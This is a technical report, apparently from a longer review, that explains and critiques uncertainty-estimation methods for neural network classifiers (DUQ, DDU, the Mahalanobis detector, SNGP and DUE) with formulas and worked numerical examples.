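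Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also tested their network in DUQ, which normally uses a gradient penalty to encourage the same property without guaranteeing it. They trained both versions on pictures of clothing. With their network, the AUROC for distinguishing clothing from handwritten digits rose from 0.862 to 0.896, and the AUROC for distinguishing it from notMNIST, another image set, rose from 0.900 to 0.964. Classification accuracy on the clothing rose from 0.889 to 0.899. But this experiment used $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 3$, so the theorem guaranteed no positive lower factor, and the improvement can't have come from a guarantee against feature collapse. The two networks also had different architectures, which could account for the gain. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi did use a positive lower factor, $\alpha = 2$, on the two-moons problem, where the region of high confidence stayed closer to the training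 data than it did with the gradient penalty.

### Pixel distance and irrelevant variables

For an image, all these guarantees concern the distance between pixel values. Consider a 32 × 32 grey-scale image of alternating black (0) and white (1) stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by 1, so the shifted image is $\sqrt{1024} = 32$ away from the original. An image with all pixels at 0.5 is only 16 away. A bi-Lipschitz network has to keep the two striped images at least $32L_1$ apart in feature space, although most people would call them the same picture. It also has to keep the grey image within $16L_2$ of the original stripes.

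Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together usually lead a network to preserve a meaningful distance rather than pixel distance, because the upper bound suppresses reactions to meaningless changes and the lower bound preserves reactions to meaningful ones. But both bounds apply equally to all changes of the same size, so the upper bound also limits reactions to meaningful changes and the lower bound also forces reactions to meaningless ones. If the features reflect meaning, the training labels or the architecture must be responsible.

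Preserving distances can also make classification harder. In the earlier example from the DUQ paper, the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$. A classifier that measures distance to a class centre does best if it maps all members of a class to the same point. The lower bound prevents this, because it keeps the features of (1, −2) and (1, 2) at least $4L_1$ apart even though both inputs belong to the same class. The upper bound keeps the features of (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) within $0.02L_2$ of each other, although these inputs belong to different classes.

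Keeping irrelevant variables can even make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Suppose there are 1,000 irrelevant variables instead of one, all standard normal, and the features preserve every distance exactly. The irrelevant variables contribute about 1,000 to the squared distance between a typical input and its class centre, with a standard deviation of about 45. An input with $x_1 = 5$ is extremely unusual, because a standard normal variable exceeds 5 only about three times in ten million. But $x_1$ adds only about 18 to the squared distance, well within the ordinary variation. If the network had dropped the irrelevant variables, this input would be easy to detect, because it would be 4.2 from its class centre, compared with a typical distance of 0.6.

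## Measuring distance to class centres: DUQ and DDU

DUQ and DDU both give each class a centre in feature space and score a new input by its distance from the centres. DUQ builds this distance into the classifier and trains the whole network with it, while DDU trains an ordinary softmax classifier and measures distance afterwards.

### Kernel values and centroids

Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in their 2020 paper, is a form of RBF network. In place of a softmax layer it has a weight matrix $W_c$ and a centroid $e_c$ for each class $c$. The centroid is a vector of $n$ numbers that marks the centre of the class. The network multiplies the features $h(x)$ by $W_c$ and computes a kernel value:

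$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\frac{1}{n}\|W_c h(x) - e_c\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The numerator is the mean squared difference between the coordinates of $W_c h(x)$ and those of the centroid. The length scale $\sigma$ sets how quickly the kernel value falls with distance. At $\sigma = 0.1$, mean squared differences of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09 give kernel values of about 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01.

The network predicts the class with the highest kernel value, and that value is also its certainty. Unlike softmax probabilities, kernel values don't have to add up to one, so an input far from every centroid gets a value near zero for every class.

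Because each class has a separate matrix, the model can ignore some features for one class and still use them for others. In the CIFAR-10 network, which has 512 features and centroids of the same length, each matrix has 262,144 weights. The matrices can also discard information that the features preserve. If every $W_c$ maps some direction to zero, a change in that direction has no effect on the score.

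For an input whose label is $t$, the training loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L = -\log K_t - \sum_{c \ne t} \log(1 - K_c)$$

The first term equals the mean squared distance to the correct centroid divided by $2\sigma^2$, so it pulls the input towards that centroid however far away it is. Van Amersfoort and colleagues blame vanishing gradients for much of the trouble with earlier RBF networks. The other terms push the input away from the wrong centroids, but only when it is close to them. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and three classes at mean squared distances of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, the loss is 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.66 if the first class is correct and 4.50 + 0.93 + 0.15 = 5.58 if the third is correct.

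Gradient descent trains the feature extractor and the matrices, but not the centroids. Each centroid is a moving average of its class's transformed features. After each batch, which contains $n_c$ members of class $c$, the program updates a running count $N_c$ and a running sum $m_c$:

$$N_c \leftarrow \gamma N_c + (1-\gamma)\, n_c, \qquad m_c \leftarrow \gamma m_c + (1-\gamma)\sum_i W_c h(x_i), \qquad e_c = \frac{m_c}{N_c}$$

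The constant $\gamma$ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999. If a centroid coordinate is 2, the running count is 10, and a batch contains ten members of the class with an average of 3, then $\gamma = 0.99$ moves the coordinate to 2.01. This slow movement keeps training stable. According to the paper, the update would reach the centroids with the lowest loss if the network stopped changing. This is exactly true only for the first term of the loss, because a class mean minimizes the squared distances to its own members but not the terms that involve other classes. Those terms also push the centroids farther apart with every batch, so van Amersfoort and colleagues add a penalty on large weights to stop the drift.

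Without a gradient penalty, DUQ classified 94.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 94.1% for a softmax network. The loss seems to work less well with many classes. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get DUQ's training to converge on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in 100 classes.

### The two-sided gradient penalty

The loss draws training inputs towards their centroids and does nothing to keep other inputs away. To make the network respond to changes in its input, DUQ adds a gradient penalty to the loss:

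$$\lambda\left[\left\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\right\|^2 - 1\right]^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ gives the rate at which the sum of the kernel values changes with each input number, and its length is the rate of change in the steepest direction. The penalty is zero when this length is 1 and grows as the length moves away from 1 in either direction. For example, the penalty is $4\lambda$ when the squared length is 3 and $\lambda$ when it is 0.

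A one-sided penalty, $\lambda\max(0, \|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c\|^2 - 1)$, only discourages steepness. A network that gives the same output for every input incurs no penalty, even though its features have collapsed completely. The two-sided version also penalizes flatness, and van Amersfoort and colleagues found they needed it even for the two-moons problem.

They call their explanation speculative, because the penalty "has no effect on sensitivity in directions orthogonal to the local Jacobian" (here, the gradient). This is a serious gap. In the earlier example, the label depends on $x_1$ and not on $x_2$. If the sum of the kernel values rises at a rate of 1 with $x_1$ and doesn't change with $x_2$, its gradient is (1, 0) and the penalty is zero, even though the network ignores $x_2$. For a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient covers one direction out of 3,072. The penalty therefore doesn't provide the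 lower bound that a bi-Lipschitz function requires.

The gradient penalty also conflicts with the classification loss. The loss is lowest when a training input lies exactly on its centroid, but the kernel value peaks there, so its gradient is zero. If the other kernel values are negligible, the penalty at that point is $\lambda$. Training has to compromise by leaving inputs slightly off their centroids or by making the features change steeply around those inputs.

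Penalizing the gradients of the features themselves would match the theory better, but there are hundreds of features, and computing a gradient for each takes a lot of computation. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried estimating the combined size of these gradients from random projections. This worked on two moons but gave unsatisfactory results on larger datasets, so they kept penalizing the gradient of the sum of the kernel values, which is a single number.

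Liu and colleagues, who chose spectral normalization for SNGP instead, object that the penalty can make residual blocks useless. With one input and one output, the block $x + g(x)$ has a slope of $1 + g'(x)$. The easiest way to get a slope of exactly 1 is to make $g$ constant, and the block then just passes its input along. This is a good reason not to penalize every block, but DUQ applies the penalty only to the output of the whole network, so the blocks inside can still change their inputs substantially. Its residual network reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the penalty, which a chain of identity functions could not do.

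Accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide for choosing $\lambda$ because the penalty tends to lower it, and tuning $\lambda$ on the OOD test set would be cheating. For the network trained on clothing, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by how well the network detected a third dataset, notMNIST. For CIFAR-10, they used only in-distribution images and chose the $\lambda$ at which the uncertainty score best separated the network's wrong predictions from its right ones. They prefer the second procedure because a deployed system may receive inputs unlike those in any available dataset.

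### Why DUQ confuses ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

Mukhoti and colleagues point out that DUQ can give an ambiguous input the same score as an unfamiliar one. Suppose two classes have the same weight matrix, so both distances are measured in the same space, and their centroids differ by 0.6 in every coordinate. An ambiguous digit halfway between them differs from each centroid by 0.3 in every coordinate, so its mean squared distance to each is 0.09. With $\sigma = 0.1$, its score, which is the highest kernel value, is about 0.01. An unfamiliar input that differs from the first centroid by 0.3 in every coordinate, in the direction away from the second, gets the same score.

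DUQ can give an ambiguous input and an unfamiliar one the same score, even though it can learn to put the centroids of easily confused classes close together, as van Amersfoort and colleagues show on two overlapping clouds of points. If half of the labels for an ambiguous input are A and half are B, the loss is lowest when both kernel values are 0.5. An unfamiliar input at the same distance from A's centroid, on the far side from B, also has a highest kernel value of 0.5. The ambiguous input has two values of 0.5 and the unfamiliar one has only one, but DUQ's score uses only the largest value. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

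### One Gaussian per class

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) uses two separate scores. It starts with a softmax classifier, trained in the usual way except for spectral normalization and residual connections. Mukhoti and colleagues also make two small changes to help keep the network sensitive to its input. Where a block halves the image's height and width, the usual shortcut uses only one pixel from each 2 × 2 patch, so they average all four instead. They replace ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 rather than setting them to zero.

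After training, the program runs the training set through the network once more and fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped density, to the features $z = h(x)$ of each class. Class $c$, with $N_c$ of the $N$ training examples, gets a mean, a covariance matrix and a weight:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i \in c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma_c = \frac{1}{N_c - 1}\sum_{i \in c}(z_i - \mu_c)(z_i - \mu_c)^\top, \qquad \pi_c = \frac{N_c}{N}$$

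The covariance matrix describes how far the class spreads in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance $D_c$ measures distance from the mean relative to that spread:

$$D_c(z)^2 = (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}(z - \mu_c)$$

With $d$ features, the density of the training data at $z$ is then

$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \frac{e^{-D_c(z)^2/2}}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^d \det \Sigma_c}}$$

where the $\pi$ without a subscript is the usual constant. A low density means high epistemic uncertainty, and DDU then disregards the softmax output. If the density is high, the softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and shows whether the input is clear or ambiguous. The cut-off for a low density can come from the training data alone, for example a value that 99% of training inputs exceed.

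In the two-feature classifier from the beginning of the report, class A has its mean at (1.5, 0), class B has its mean at (−1.5, 0), and the difference between their logits is $2h_1$. Suppose the classes are equally common, and both have a variance of 1.5 along the first feature, a variance of 0.25 along the second, and no correlation between the features.

| Features | Squared Mahalanobis distance to nearest class | Log density | Softmax entropy (bits) |
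|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 0 | −2.0 | 0.28 |
| (0, 0) | 1.5 | −2.1 | 1.00 |
| (3, 0) | 1.5 | −2.8 | 0.02 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 9 | −6.5 | 0.28 |
| (10, 0) | 48 | −26 | 0.00 |
| (1.5, 40) | 6,400 | −3,202 | 0.28 |

The points (10, 0) and (1.5, 40), which the softmax classified confidently, now have very low densities. The ambiguous point (0, 0) is almost as dense as the centre of class A because it lies among the training data of both classes, so its ambiguity can be detected only from its entropy. The points (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5) are equally far from the centre of A in ordinary distance, but (1.5, 1.5) has a much lower density because class A hardly varies in that direction.

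The determinant in the formula affects the ranking only when the classes have different covariances, and in this example they are the same. In two dimensions, halving a class's standard deviation in every direction makes its density four times as high at the same Mahalanobis distance. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) therefore requires the full log-likelihood, rather than the Mahalanobis distance alone, whenever classes have separate covariances.

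The Gaussians could also classify inputs without the softmax layer. Mukhoti and colleagues keep the layer because the best density model maximises the overall probability of the features, while a well-calibrated classifier maximises the probability of the labels given the features. One Gaussian per class generally can't do both. In a toy problem with three classes and 4% wrong labels, a fitted Gaussian model predicted one class with certainty for an ambiguous point. Keeping the softmax layer separate also allows its output to be temperature-scaled without changing the density.

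### The earlier Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) had already fitted Gaussians to a classifier's features in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Their detector is post-hoc, meaning that it computes an uncertainty score from a trained network without changing how the network is trained. It scores an input by the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, using one covariance matrix for all classes. This shared matrix is the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) stresses that it is not the covariance of the whole dataset, which would also include the distances between the classes.

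The reason for using a shared covariance is that if every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the form of a softmax layer. In the example above, the Gaussians give a difference in log-probability of $3h_1/1.5 = 2h_1$, the same as the classifier's logits. Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian, but a softmax doesn't imply Gaussian features, because many other distributions also lead to one. Their better evidence is that classifying by the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the softmax.

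Two additions improved detection. One changes every input number by a small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction reduces the distance to the nearest class, and then measures the distance again. The other computes a distance at several layers and adds them up, with weights that come from a logistic regression on validation examples. These are the results for a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against the SVHN house numbers:

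| Score | AUROC | House numbers detected when 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.899 | 32% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.939 | 55% |
| with changed inputs | 0.983 | 92% |
| with several layers | 0.984 | 91% |
| with both | 0.991 | 96% |

The strongest version changes the input, which requires a gradient and a second run of the network, so it is not a single-pass method. The plain distance needs only one pass, but it missed almost half of the house numbers.

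DDU uses neither addition. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that Lee and colleagues needed them because nothing in the older detector's training prevented feature collapse. Mukhoti and colleagues also say the older detector depends on OOD examples for tuning. This is only partly fair, since Lee and colleagues report that it maintained its performance when tuned on in-distribution data alone.

DDU also differs in using a separate covariance for each class. In the 2023 version of their paper, Mukhoti and colleagues report that a shared covariance detected the house numbers better but did worse in all their other comparisons. However, separate covariances need far more data. A covariance matrix estimated from $N_c$ examples has nonzero variance in at most $N_c - 1$ directions, so it has no inverse when there are fewer examples than features. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and the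 Wide ResNet has 640 features, so the matrices need a correction, such as a small constant added to every variance. A shared matrix uses all 50,000 images and avoids the problem.

### The Dirty-MNIST test

Standard image sets contain few ambiguous pictures, so a detector that confuses ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs can still do well on them. Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST to expose this confusion. They created ambiguous digits with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to short codes and reconstructs them, by mixing the codes of two digits and decoding the result. They then used other networks, trained on the ordinary MNIST digits, to give each picture several plausible labels. Dirty-MNIST has 120,000 training images, half of them ambiguous and half ordinary. Pictures of clothing are the OOD inputs.

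They trained three networks on it. LeNet and VGG-16 are convolutional networks without residual connections, and the third was a residual network, ResNet-18, with spectral normalization. The table gives the AUROC for telling the clothing from the digits:

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.830 | 0.999 |

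Softmax entropy was equally mediocre in all three networks. In the residual network, density separated the clothing from the digits almost perfectly, so entropy is needed only to tell clear digits from ambiguous ones, which is how DDU is meant to work. But the comparison has no ResNet-18 without spectral normalization, so the improvement could come from the residual connections or some other difference between the networks. Clothing is also easy to tell from digits. And to remove junk from the dataset, Mukhoti and colleagues discarded pictures on which an ensemble disagreed strongly, which probably also removed digits that were both ambiguous and unfamiliar.

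A harder test used active learning, in which a program repeatedly chooses which images a person should label next. The pool contained 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The network learns little from labelled ambiguous digits, so labels are wasted if the score is high for ambiguous images as well as unfamiliar ones. Starting from 20 labelled digits, the program added the five most uncertain images at a time. With DDU's density as the score, the network reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels. With softmax entropy it never got above about 50%, and DUQ also did much worse than DDU. The gap was smaller on a pool of ordinary digits, where the network reached 90% accuracy after 160 labels with DDU and 245 with softmax entropy. The larger gap on the ambiguous pool supports the claim that ambiguity has little effect on density.

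Mukhoti and colleagues also trained the residual network on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST. The density of the test digits rose with the amount of training data and their softmax entropy stayed about the same, as the definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty require. But part of the rise in density may come from better covariance estimates rather than from greater familiarity with the digits. One percent of the data is about 120 images per digit and 2% is about 240, while ResNet-18 has 512 features, so the covariance matrices had no proper inverse until the 10% sample. The plotted log densities go down to minus several hundred trillion, which is what near-zero variances would produce.

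### What the density score cannot show

DDU can't detect collapsed inputs any better than DUQ can, because a collapsed input has the same density as a familiar one. Mukhoti and colleagues use this fact to rule out collapse when densities differ. The densities of the clothing and digit images did not overlap in their residual network, so none of those clothing images had collapsed onto a digit, though other kinds of images might. An overlap wouldn't prove collapse, because points on opposite sides of a class mean can have equal densities and quite different features.

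The density also relies on the assumption that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud, and it can mislead when that assumption is wrong. Suppose half the members of a class lie near −3 on some feature and half near 3, as might happen with sevens written with and without a crossbar. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 3. An unfamiliar input at 0, where there are no training data, gets a density about 1.6 times that of a typical member of the class.

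Densities also can't be compared directly between networks. Multiplying a network's 512 features by 10, for example, lowers every log density by 1,179 without changing which inputs look unusual. A log density of −500 may be normal for one network and unusual for another, so each network needs its own cut-off. Even with a suitable cut-off, a high density means only that the input resembles the training data, and the classifier can still assign it to the wrong class.

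## Gaussian-process output layers: SNGP and DUE

DDU computes its density after training and leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged. SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process) and DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation) change the output layer so that the probabilities should become less confident far from the training data. Both keep a residual feature extractor with spectral normalization and put an approximate Gaussian process on top. SNGP approximates the Gaussian process with random Fourier features, and DUE uses a small set of learned reference points, called inducing points.

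### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For any finite set of inputs, the function's values at those inputs have a joint normal distribution. Before training, each value has a mean of zero and, in the simplest case, a variance of 1. A kernel gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. SNGP uses the RBF kernel on the features:

$$k(h, h') = e^{-\|h-h'\|^2/2}$$

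Functions from this distribution have nearly equal values at nearby points and nearly unrelated values at distant ones. Training data then rule out most of the functions. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between a new input and each training input, $y$ the training outputs and $\sigma_n^2$ the variance of the noise in them. The function's value at the new input has this mean and variance:

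$$\mu = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v = 1 - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

Far from all the training inputs, $k_*$ is close to zero. The mean therefore returns to 0 and the variance to 1, their values before training. With a single training point whose output is 1, and a noise variance of 0.1, the formulas give:

| Distance from the training point | Kernel value | Mean | Variance |
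|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues call this property distance awareness, and define it as uncertainty that rises with the average squared distance to the training data. A Gaussian process doesn't meet that definition. Suppose half the training inputs are at −3 and half at 3. The average squared distance is 9 at the empty midpoint and 18 at either cluster, so the definition requires more uncertainty at the clusters than at the midpoint. A Gaussian process is instead uncertain at the midpoint and confident at the clusters, because its variance depends mostly on the nearest training inputs. The definition is at fault here, since the Gaussian process's behaviour is more useful.

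The exact formulas are impractical for image classifiers, so SNGP and DUE need approximations. Inverting $K$ takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples, and for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 the matrix has 2.5 billion entries. The formulas also assume numerical outputs with normally distributed noise, which class labels don't fit.

### The best worst-case prediction

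Liu and colleagues argue that the safest prediction on an unfamiliar input gives every class the same probability. They measure predictions with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), so lower is better. They reject calibration error as a measure because a classifier can ignore its input, always predict the overall class frequencies, and still be perfectly calibrated.

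Inside the training domain, the data show how often each label occurs. Outside it the labels could be anything, so the argument assumes the worst labels for whatever the model predicts. Suppose a mole classifier receives an unfamiliar kind of lesion. If it predicts "benign" with probability 0.9, its Brier score is 0.02 if the lesion is benign and 1.62 if it is malignant. An even split scores 0.5 in both cases, and every other prediction scores worse than 0.5 for one of the two labels. Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any number of classes $K$ and for a family of scores that includes the log loss. They conclude that the best worst-case prediction is

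$$p(y \mid x) = q\, p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + (1 - q)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the model's own prediction and $q$ is the probability that the input belongs to the training domain.

Liu and colleagues assume $q$ is known, but finding it is the hard part. They say in an appendix that they only want to show that a good prediction has to depend on $q$, not to provide an algorithm. Their proof also handles inputs inside and outside the domain separately, so it supports the formula when $q$ is 1 or 0, but not necessarily in between. Suppose $q$ is 0.5 and the model's own prediction is 0.9 for "benign", so the formula gives 0.7. If every lesion from outside the domain is malignant, this one is benign with probability 0.45, and the formula's expected Brier score is 0.62, which is worse than the 0.5 from an even split.

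The assumption about labels is also very pessimistic. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, an extended version of the SNGP paper, that an uneven prediction can be sensible when an unfamiliar class resembles a familiar one. For example, if a classifier was trained on trucks but not pickup trucks, it is reasonable for it to favour "truck" when given a pickup. At the other extreme, a photograph of a carpet has no correct label, so the Brier score is undefined.

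Even if we accept the argument, it shows only that a model needs to determine whether an input is inside the training domain. Distance from the training data is a plausible way to do that, but the proof doesn't require it.

### SNGP: random waves and a linear layer

SNGP approximates the kernel with random Fourier features. It turns the features $h$ into $D$ new numbers, each of which is a wave across feature space:

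$$\phi_j(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos(w_j \cdot h + b_j)$$

The program draws each entry of $w_j$ from a standard normal distribution and $b_j$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, and never trains them. The identity $2\cos A \cos B = \cos(A-B) + \cos(A+B)$ splits the product of a wave's values at $h$ and $h'$ into a part that depends on $w_j \cdot (h - h')$ and a part that depends on $2b_j$. The second part averages to zero over random $b_j$. The average of $\cos(w \cdot (h-h'))$ over random $w$ is exactly $e^{-\|h-h'\|^2/2}$, the RBF kernel, so $\phi(h)\cdot\phi(h')$ is approximately $k(h,h')$. With $D = 1{,}024$, the number Liu and colleagues used for the Wide ResNet, the typical error for distant points is about 0.03.

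A linear layer on these waves, $z_k = \beta_k \cdot \phi(h)$, behaves like a Gaussian process for each class if the weights $\beta_k$ have a standard normal prior. Gradient descent can train $\beta_k$ and the feature extractor together, as with an ordinary output layer. The remaining computations involve matrices of size $D \times D$, regardless of the number of training examples.

Training produces one value for each weight, but uncertainty requires a distribution. The Laplace approximation centres a normal distribution on the trained weights and takes its inverse covariance, called the precision matrix, from the curvature of the loss:

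$$\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for training example $i$, and $\phi_i$ is that example's vector of waves. The identity matrix $I$ comes from the prior. The program computes the sum in one pass through the training data and inverts the result once. The variance of a new input's logit is $v_k = \phi^\top \Sigma_k\, \phi$. This variance is small if many training examples have similar $\phi$ and large if none do.

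Suppose there are only two waves and 100 training examples, all with $\phi = (1, 0)$. If every $p$ is 0.9, each example adds 0.09 to the precision in that direction, and the total is 1 + 9 = 10. The results depend heavily on how confident the classifier is on its training data:

| $p$ on the training examples | Variance along (1, 0) | Variance along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 |
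| 0.999 | 0.91 | 1 |

An unfamiliar direction has ten times the variance of the familiar one at $p = 0.9$, but almost the same variance at $p = 0.999$. A confident prediction hardly changes when the weights change, so the example provides little information about them. This is a problem for modern image classifiers, which usually fit their training data with very high confidence. More training data or a weaker prior widens the gap. In their 2020 experiments, Liu and colleagues multiplied the identity matrix by 0.001, which raises the variance in the unfamiliar direction to 1,000, compared with about 1 in the familiar direction at $p = 0.99$.

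For the Wide ResNet, Liu and colleagues also put two steps between the feature extractor and the waves. They compressed the features to 128 numbers with a random matrix, which discards some directions. They also applied layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the features and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) become the same vector. An input can therefore have features far from those of any training example and still be indistinguishable from one in the Gaussian process. Liu and colleagues found that performance was not sensitive to these settings, but the two steps weaken the claim that SNGP preserves distances from input to output.

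### From variance to prediction

The network now has a mean and a variance for each logit. In 2020, Liu and colleagues drew ten sets of logits from the corresponding normal distributions, applied the softmax to each and averaged the results. This needs no further runs of the network, so SNGP is still a single-pass method. Liu and colleagues replaced sampling with a mean-field formula in 2022, after finding that the two performed similarly:

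$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda v}}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\pi}{8} \approx 0.39$$

A higher variance shrinks the logits and brings the probabilities closer together. For two classes with logits of 4 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.982 when the variance is zero. A variance of 1 lowers this only to 0.967, and it takes a variance of 1,000 to lower it to 0.55. If the prior variance is 1, the variance can never lower confidence much, so most of the fall in confidence on unfamiliar inputs has to come from the mean logits returning to zero.

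The overall scale of the variance therefore affects the probabilities. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the scale that minimizes log loss on a small held-out set of familiar data, and compare its effect to temperature scaling. This can make the classifier well calibrated on familiar inputs, but these data contain no information about the right level of confidence on unfamiliar ones. The scale doesn't change how inputs rank by variance, and Liu and colleagues report that it generally had little effect on OOD detection.

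For detection in 2020, they used a score that depends on the size of the logits:

$$u(x) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With two classes, logits of (0, 0) give a score of 0.5 and logits of (5, 5) give 0.007, although the softmax assigns each class a probability of 0.5 in both cases. The score can therefore distinguish an unfamiliar input, whose logits should be near zero, from an ambiguous one with two high logits. But training doesn't ensure that ambiguous inputs get high logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax and the classification loss unchanged.

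### DUE: learned reference points

DUE belongs to deep kernel learning, a family of methods in which a neural network computes the features and a Gaussian process makes predictions from them. Van Amersfoort and colleagues keep the RBF kernel itself, or a similar one, and summarize the $N$ training examples with $m$ inducing points. At each of these locations in feature space, the model learns a normal distribution over the function's value. The time needed for the matrix calculations then grows with $m^2 N$ instead of $N^3$.

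Training works as follows:

1. The program runs 1,000 random training examples through the network and divides their features into $m$ clusters. The cluster centres become the first inducing points, and the average distance between the features sets the kernel's initial length scale, the distance over which its value falls off.
2. For each batch, it applies spectral normalization, computes the features and gets predictions from the inducing points.
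3. It adjusts the network, the inducing points, their distributions and the kernel's settings together, by gradient ascent on a single objective.

That objective is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(y_i \mid f(x_i))\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\right)$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts the training labels, averaged over its uncertainty about the function $f$. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the learned distribution $q(u)$ over the values at the inducing points is from the prior $p(u)$. The ELBO never exceeds the log marginal likelihood, the log of the probability that the whole model assigns to the training outputs, and comes close to it with enough inducing points.

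For a new input, DUE runs the network only once, as SNGP does, then draws 32 samples of the function values, averages their softmax outputs and uses the entropy of the average as its uncertainty score. Far from every inducing point, the kernel values are near zero and the function's variance returns to its prior value. But an ambiguous input also has high predictive entropy, so DUE's classification score mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity, even though the Gaussian process has a separate variance that could distinguish them. In regression, DUE uses that variance directly.

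Van Amersfoort and colleagues needed only ten inducing points to classify CIFAR-10 with DUE. Accuracy was 95.6% with 10 points and 95.5% with 1,000, and the log loss hardly changed. With ten points for ten classes, DUE is similar to DUQ, because its uncertainty also depends on the distance to a few learned centres. The comparison covers only familiar test images, so it doesn't show whether ten points are enough for OOD detection.

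### Does the training objective encourage feature collapse?

Earlier deep kernel methods had no constraint on the feature extractor. Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that this was a serious mistake, because the objective itself pushes the network towards feature collapse. They build on Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, who analysed the marginal likelihood for regression. Apart from a constant, its logarithm is

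$$-\tfrac12 \log\det(K + \sigma_n^2 I) \;-\; \tfrac12\, y^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y$$

The first term is usually called the complexity penalty and the second the data fit. Ober and colleagues show that the data fit has the same value for every kernel once training has found the best overall scale. Write $K + \sigma_n^2 I = sA$, where $s$ is the scale. The expression becomes

$$-\tfrac{N}{2}\log s - \tfrac12 \log\det A - \frac{y^\top A^{-1} y}{2s}$$

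Setting its derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $s = y^\top A^{-1} y / N$, so the last term is always $-N/2$. Ober and colleagues infer that training improves the likelihood mainly by reducing the determinant of $A$. The determinant is smallest when the training points are highly correlated, and a flexible network can increase their correlation by moving their features closer together. Van Amersfoort and colleagues add that, if the noise can shrink to zero, the likelihood grows without limit as the features of two points merge.

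In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), the researchers who named deep kernel learning, point out that $s$ varies with the kernel and the training outputs, so the term $-\frac{N}{2}\log s$ still measures data fit. If it didn't, they note, the argument would apply to every common kernel. A plain Gaussian process could always reduce the determinant by choosing a very long length scale, and its fits would look almost like straight lines, which doesn't happen in practice.

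Two training points are enough to check this. Let the noise be 1% of the kernel's variance, and compare uncorrelated features with features so close that their correlation is 0.99:

| Outputs | Correlation | Determinant term | Scale term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 2.3 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| (1, −1) | 0.99 | 1.61 | −3.91 | −2.3 |

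Moving the points together improves the determinant term by the same amount whether or not their outputs agree. If the outputs agree, the total rises. If they differ, the scale term more than cancels the gain and the total falls. Without noise, it would fall without limit as the points merge. Wilson and colleagues are therefore right that the objective doesn't always favour collapse, but it does favour collapse among points with the same output, which in classification would mean squeezing each class together.

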